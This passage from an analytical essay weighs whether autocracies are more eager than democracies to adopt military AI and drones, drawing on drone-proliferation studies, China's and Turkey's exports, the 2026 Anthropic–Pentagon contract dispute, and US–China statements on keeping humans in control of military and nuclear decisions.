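The 2026 article adds that soldiers who secretly oppose the regime might refuse an order to launch. Everyone between the ruler and the weapon has a chance to refuse, and algorithms could reduce the number of people involved. Horowitz concludes that autocracies might be more willing to accept dangerous uses of AI in their nuclear systems.

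But people who can refuse an order can also catch a mistake. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly suspected a false alarm and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Petrov was not disloyal, but a ruler who had automated his job to guard against disloyalty would also have removed the person who caught the error.

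In the Texas National Security Review interview, Horowitz also described a motive against automation. All leaders like control, he said, and they want to be able to back out of a crisis, which an automatic launch would prevent. He drew on the political scientist Dan Reiter's argument that leaders have more control over escalation than many theories assume. Horowitz thinks the desire for control has been the stronger influence so far, and he points to several nuclear powers' pledges to keep humans in charge. The two motives are partly compatible, because an autocrat can remove officers from the chain of command and still insist on making the final decision himself.

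The Soviet Perimeter system, which Horowitz discusses as an early example of automation, doesn't fit the argument about distrust very well. It was meant to ensure retaliation if an American first strike cut off the Soviet leadership, and fear of such a strike explains it better than distrust does. In most accounts, according to Horowitz, the system would have passed the authority to launch to local commanders, so it would have relied on officers, whom an autocrat supposedly distrusts.

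Horowitz gives this kind of fear more weight than regime type. He mainly argues in the article that states are more likely to take risks with AI if they doubt that their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. North Korea, one of his examples, is both an autocracy and highly vulnerable, so if it automated its nuclear forces, it would be hard to tell which was the reason.

### What democracies want from unmanned weapons

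Sauer and Schörnig tried to explain why democracies had taken the lead in military drones. They used the 2011 edition of *The Military Balance*, an annual survey of the world's armed forces, which listed 34 countries with medium or heavy drones. Of these, 24 were democracies, meaning they scored at least 6 on an index from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

Sauer and Schörnig think unmanned weapons appeal to democracies for three reasons:

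- Elected leaders want to limit military spending in peacetime, and drones seem cheaper than aircraft with crews.
- Voters turn against wars that don't seem necessary when their own soldiers die without visible progress.
- Democracies tend to take the laws of war more seriously, and a drone can wait for a clear shot without risking a pilot.

They cite the 2011 intervention in Libya as an example of the politics involved. The Obama administration argued that it did not need authorization from Congress, partly because no American ground troops were at risk.

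Wealth is an alternative explanation, since most rich countries are democracies. Sauer and Schörnig reply that even rich governments have to choose what to buy. In 2004, for instance, the US Army gave up the Comanche, a fast and stealthy helicopter, in favor of drones that were then less advanced. This shows that wealth doesn't determine every choice, but one American decision can't separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth. Their count of countries can't either, because it doesn't compare rich democracies with rich autocracies.

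Sauer and Schörnig also doubt that drones provide the benefits democracies hope for. The costs were unclear, and strikes along the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan seemed less precise than supporters of drones had promised. But leaders can want a weapon for benefits it turns out not to provide. An autocrat can likewise want robots because he hopes they will protect him from his officers, even if they turn out not to.

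Democratic leaders and autocrats may want different machines, because democratic leaders worry about their soldiers' safety and autocrats worry about their loyalty. A remotely piloted drone with a staff of 170 suits a democracy because it keeps the crew out of danger, but it does much less for an autocrat who wants to trust as few people as possible. He would probably care more about how many machines each operator can control, whether he can supervise the operators closely, and whether he can use the machines against his own population. Counting drones alone would therefore be a poor test of Horowitz's argument.

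### From appetite to advantage

Horowitz's argument about distrust is mainly about appetite, meaning how much a government wants military AI, rather than adoption (whether its armed forces use it) or advantage (whether the state gains on its rivals as a result). The argument gives a plausible reason for a ruler who fears his army to want machines even if he has plenty of soldiers. It does not establish that autocracies want military AI more than democracies do. Democracies have strong reasons of their own, and neither Horowitz nor Sauer and Schörnig measures how strong the competing motives are.

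Horowitz's word "embrace" suggests adoption as well, but a ruler's fear doesn't give him the money or organizational capital he needs. He might make up for a lack of organizational capital by creating a new force, at least for simple tasks. He might also buy or copy what others have developed. Sauer and Schörnig note that authoritarian states can put massive resources into refining copied designs, and that China was displaying about 25 drone models by 2010. Even if a state had the hardware, it would still be unclear how well its forces could use it.

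Autocracies could adopt military AI widely without becoming stronger relative to democracies. A ruler who chooses machines because they obey him may end up with a force that is worse at fighting other states than a well-trained army would be. He could still prefer that force, since it may keep him in power.

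## Whether regime type predicts who adopts and who gains

Armed drones are the closest thing to a real test of Horowitz's idea that autocrats want machines in place of soldiers. They remove the pilot from the aircraft, and enough countries have sought them for researchers to look for patterns. Horowitz and his colleagues have done this in two studies, which differ on how regime type matters.

### The drone studies

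In *Droning On* (2017), Fuhrmann and Horowitz assembled the first systematic data set on the spread of drones. They found that countries facing terrorism or territorial disputes were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programs, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that each had its own incentives. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated drones, which is consistent with adoption-capacity theory.

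Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had already proposed in a 2016 essay, *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*, that autocrats have an incentive to acquire armed drones because they need only a few loyal operators to run a drone force. But the low rate among mixed regimes does not fit this explanation well. Mixed regimes are often unstable, and their leaders have plenty of reason to fear the army. If fear of a coup were the main source of demand, these leaders should be among the keenest buyers. Perhaps they wanted armed drones but lacked the means, since having a program depends on capacity as well as desire.

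The second study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), follows countries from 1994 to 2019 and examines whether they pursued armed drones and whether they obtained them. The effect of regime type was not statistically significant from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to obtain them. Countries seeking status were also more likely to pursue them, which gives some rulers a motive unrelated to their soldiers.

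In the second period, non-democracies were over four times as likely as democracies to pursue armed drones, according to ThePrint's *China has become a major exporter of armed drones*, a news report on the research. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann wrote in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) that non-democracies were more than eight times as likely to acquire them. These ratios rest on fairly few cases, since only 18 countries obtained armed drones in those nine years.

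Before 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. All three are democracies, but with so few owners it is very hard to detect any effect of regime type on acquisition. The result for 1994 to 2010 is therefore weak evidence that regime type made no difference.

The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to. The 2022 study compares democracies with non-democracies, a group that can include both autocracies and mixed regimes. If autocracies were keen on armed drones and mixed regimes were not, combining them could make non-democracies look much like democracies. The 2017 pattern could then have existed before 2011 without showing up in the 2022 study.

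### China's entry into the market

Horowitz and his coauthors attribute the change after 2010 to China, which began selling armed drones when the United States mostly would not. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987 meant to stop the spread of missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction. Members are supposed to avoid exporting systems that can carry more than 500 kilograms farther than 300 kilometers. The agreement treated drones as missiles because in 1987 they mostly flew one-way or very short missions. It later covered large armed drones that return to base.

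China is not a member, though it says it follows the guidelines and that the drones it exports fall just below the limits. It was negotiating with Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates by 2011, ThePrint reports. Of the 18 countries that obtained armed drones from 2011 to 2019, 11 bought them from China, and nine of those were non-democracies in the year of their first purchase. The United States sold armed drones only to France. It turned down Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and all four bought Chinese drones instead.

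Autocrats feared their armies long before 2011, so that fear cannot by itself explain a sudden change in behavior. The supply of armed drones changed when a new seller entered the market and dealt mainly with non-democracies. That would have produced a gap between regime types even if every kind of government had wanted the drones equally.

The results do not rule out the possibility that autocracies wanted drones more than democracies did all along but could not get them. China could only sell drones to governments that wanted them, and the four countries that Washington refused clearly did. Horowitz and colleagues found no significant difference in pursuit between regime types before 2011. This is some evidence against a difference in demand, since a country can pursue a weapon it fails to get. But pursuit also depends partly on supply, because governments may not bother to pursue what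 nobody will sell them.

If non-democracies were about four times as likely as democracies to pursue armed drones and eight times as likely to acquire them, those that tried were roughly twice as likely to succeed. This is a crude inference from two separate estimates, but it is consistent with non-democracies having an easier supplier. It does not explain the fourfold gap in pursuit. Non-democracies could have wanted armed drones more, expected to buy them easily, or both.

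The conditions of sale mattered as well as the number of sellers. From 2015, American policy required buyers to follow international law and not to use armed drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. The United States could also cut off spare parts and ammunition. China imposed fewer restrictions, and Horowitz and colleagues quote a retired Chinese general who counted this among China's main advantages in selling arms. A ruler who planned to use drones at home would have had good reason to prefer Chinese ones.

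That difference in demand between types of government comes from a wish to use force freely, which a ruler could have even if he trusted his soldiers completely. Researchers could test the argument about distrust more directly by looking at whom rulers put in charge of the drones. Giving them to a presidential guard or a separate corps of loyalists would fit the argument much better than giving them to the regular air force.

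Later changes in the drone market offer another test. Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014, and Turkey had overtaken China by 2021, according to CNAS (2024). Six more countries acquired military drones in 2022, and all of them bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The United States loosened its export rules in July 2020 by moving drones that fly slower than 800 kilometers per hour into a less restricted category. Horowitz and colleagues expected American sales to erode the advantage of non-democracies. If the gap in adoption closes once democracies can buy drones as easily, supply was probably the main cause, but if it persists, that would strengthen the case that non-democracies want drones more.

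### From owning drones to gaining from them

The armed drones in these studies are an imperfect stand-in for AI because most still need pilots on the ground. A country's decision to buy them is therefore weak evidence about whether it would let software make decisions.

AI also differs from drones in its supply, because governments can't easily stop open-weight models from spreading. Limits on supply explain much of the pattern in drone adoption, but they may be a lower barrier for AI software. They could still matter for the chips that run AI, and the United States restricts the sale of those chips to China.

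Counting owners also doesn't show whether they gained anything. When Turkey supplied armed drones to the government in Tripoli during Libya's civil war in 2019, it also sent Turkish pilots and provided training. The Libyan government gained a capability its own forces did not yet have the skills to provide. Foreign pilots might even appeal to an autocrat because they have less stake in local politics, but he would then depend on another state.

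Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, report that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, and that 91 non-state groups launched drone attacks, up from six. Results have varied widely. In its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan destroyed about $1 billion worth of Armenian equipment with Turkish drones. It also turned old Soviet crop dusters into drones and flew them as bait, so that Armenia would switch on its air defenses and reveal their locations. In January 2024, the Congolese army tried to stop a revival of the M23 rebellion with a drone strike that killed the rebels' intelligence chief, but the rebellion grew, helped by Rwandan support.

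Azerbaijan, an autocracy, gained by combining cheap aircraft with a clever plan. Ukraine, a democracy, has used drones to hold off a much larger army. Schwartz and colleagues attribute quick victories with drones to the other side's weaknesses, such as poor air defenses, too few drones of its own or bad defensive tactics. The type of government doesn't seem to have mattered most in any of these cases, though a few prominent wars aren't enough evidence to conclude that it never matters.

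In *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (2022), Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied 18 years of armed drone programs and found that they were associated with significant reductions in terrorism. This is an average, and it doesn't settle whether democracies or autocracies benefited more. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann argued that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" in wars between states because air defenses could shoot them down, although governments would keep using them against terrorists and domestic opponents. Azerbaijan's victory and the war in Ukraine make the forecast about wars between states look too cautious, at least where air defenses are weak or one side has drones in very large numbers.

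### China's own armed forces

China's drone exports show that it has the industrial base for large unmanned forces, but they are weaker evidence about its army. *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* cites a count of 220 Chinese drones delivered to 16 countries over a decade. In *China's Drone Diplomacy*, Fiala attributes these exports partly to a national strategy that emphasized unmanned weapons and helped state-owned firms find a place in the arms market.

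The People's Liberation Army has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no wartime record of its use of AI to compare with Ukraine's. Its political structure could help or hinder its use of AI. The army answers to the Communist Party, and political officers share authority with commanders in its units. AI could help the party watch those commanders more closely, because a headquarters that receives the same sensor data as a unit can check what its commander reports. But battle management depends on speed, and an officer who needs political approval may not be able to act on an AI recommendation in time. If the party dropped that requirement to gain speed, it would give up some of its control.

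The Chinese government has also used drones to monitor the Uyghur population in Xinjiang, as Schwartz and colleagues note. This shows an interest in machines for domestic control, but not that Chinese leaders want to replace soldiers they distrust. Rivalry with the United States would give China a strong reason to want military AI under any kind of government, so its investment alone doesn't show how much distrust of soldiers adds to that motive.

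### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Horowitz and his CNAS coauthors thought in 2018 that China had an edge in drawing private companies into military work. A 2026 dispute in the United States seems at first to support them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

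The negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck one down in August as "unlawful retaliation". She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

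The following month an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

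Horowitz thought the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was needless. He had overseen the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The policy defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he agreed with Anthropic that large language models were not ready to run such weapons. He said the Pentagon was not using them that way and, as far as he knew, was not asking to. Autonomous weapons also generally have to work without a data link, so a model that runs only in a remote data center is a poor fit for them. He objected mainly to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", which he thinks nobody can define. He thought the worry about mass surveillance was reasonable, but he worried more about other agencies than about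 the Pentagon.

If Horowitz is right, Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the American military of a weapon it was about to have. The government's designation had a more immediate effect. It restricted the use of Claude by the military and by contractors in Pentagon work, and so limited adoption more than the company's conditions had. How much this matters depends on whether other American companies can supply something as good on terms the Pentagon accepts.

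The case partly supports the CNAS claim, because an American company could set conditions on a military contract, refuse to drop them and win at least part of its case in court. But the government also had ways to apply pressure, and the appeals court let it keep one of them. Anthropic has argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, American companies may give in more readily or avoid military contracts.

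The dispute also shows that autocrats aren't the only leaders who worry about the people behind the machines, because any government that buys software from a private company depends on people it doesn't command.

A proper comparison would need cases of Chinese companies that resisted their own military. Such companies would be much less likely than American ones to sue or publish their objections, so outsiders will find friction between companies and the military more easily in the United States. An absence of public disputes in China could mean that companies are cooperating willingly, complying under pressure, or quietly delaying.

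### What leaders have said about human control

Official statements suggest that the US and Chinese governments agree more than the argument about autocracies implies. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

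Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much narrower category. China's account, quoted by Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military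 AI*.

The September announcements are stronger evidence than Bessent's remarks, because both governments published them in nearly the same words and outsiders can check whether the dialogue takes place. Nobody can easily check a promise about human control, because an inspector looking at a drone or missile could not see how much its software decides, and a government could change the software after the inspection.

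The promises also allow a great deal of automation. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the 1980s, including ship-mounted guns that can shoot down incoming missiles on their own once an operator switches them on. A commander who launches a swarm of drones and lets them choose their targets is involved in the decision, at least in Bessent's sense. Horowitz worries more about senior leaders who trust AI too much when it recommends a course of action. A leader who approves every recommendation would keep the promise without exercising much judgment.

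The promises are also weak evidence against the argument about distrust, because an autocrat could automate his officers' jobs, keep the final decision for himself, and still comply with the wording of the 2024 statement. To tell whether he had done this, one would need to know how many people stand between his order and the weapon, and whether any of them can refuse.

The United States publishes more about its rules than China does. Horowitz points to legal duties, written guidance on the use of force and a review process for autonomous weapons. Schneider asked how much these would be worth under leaders who ignored the law, and Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon, whatever the technology. His answer separates the legal question from the technical one, but it also implies that published rules are evidence of conduct only if the government follows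 them. American courts, journalists and companies can sometimes expose a breach. Outsiders have fewer such checks on China, so a promise from its government is weaker evidence of what its military does than the same promise from the United States.
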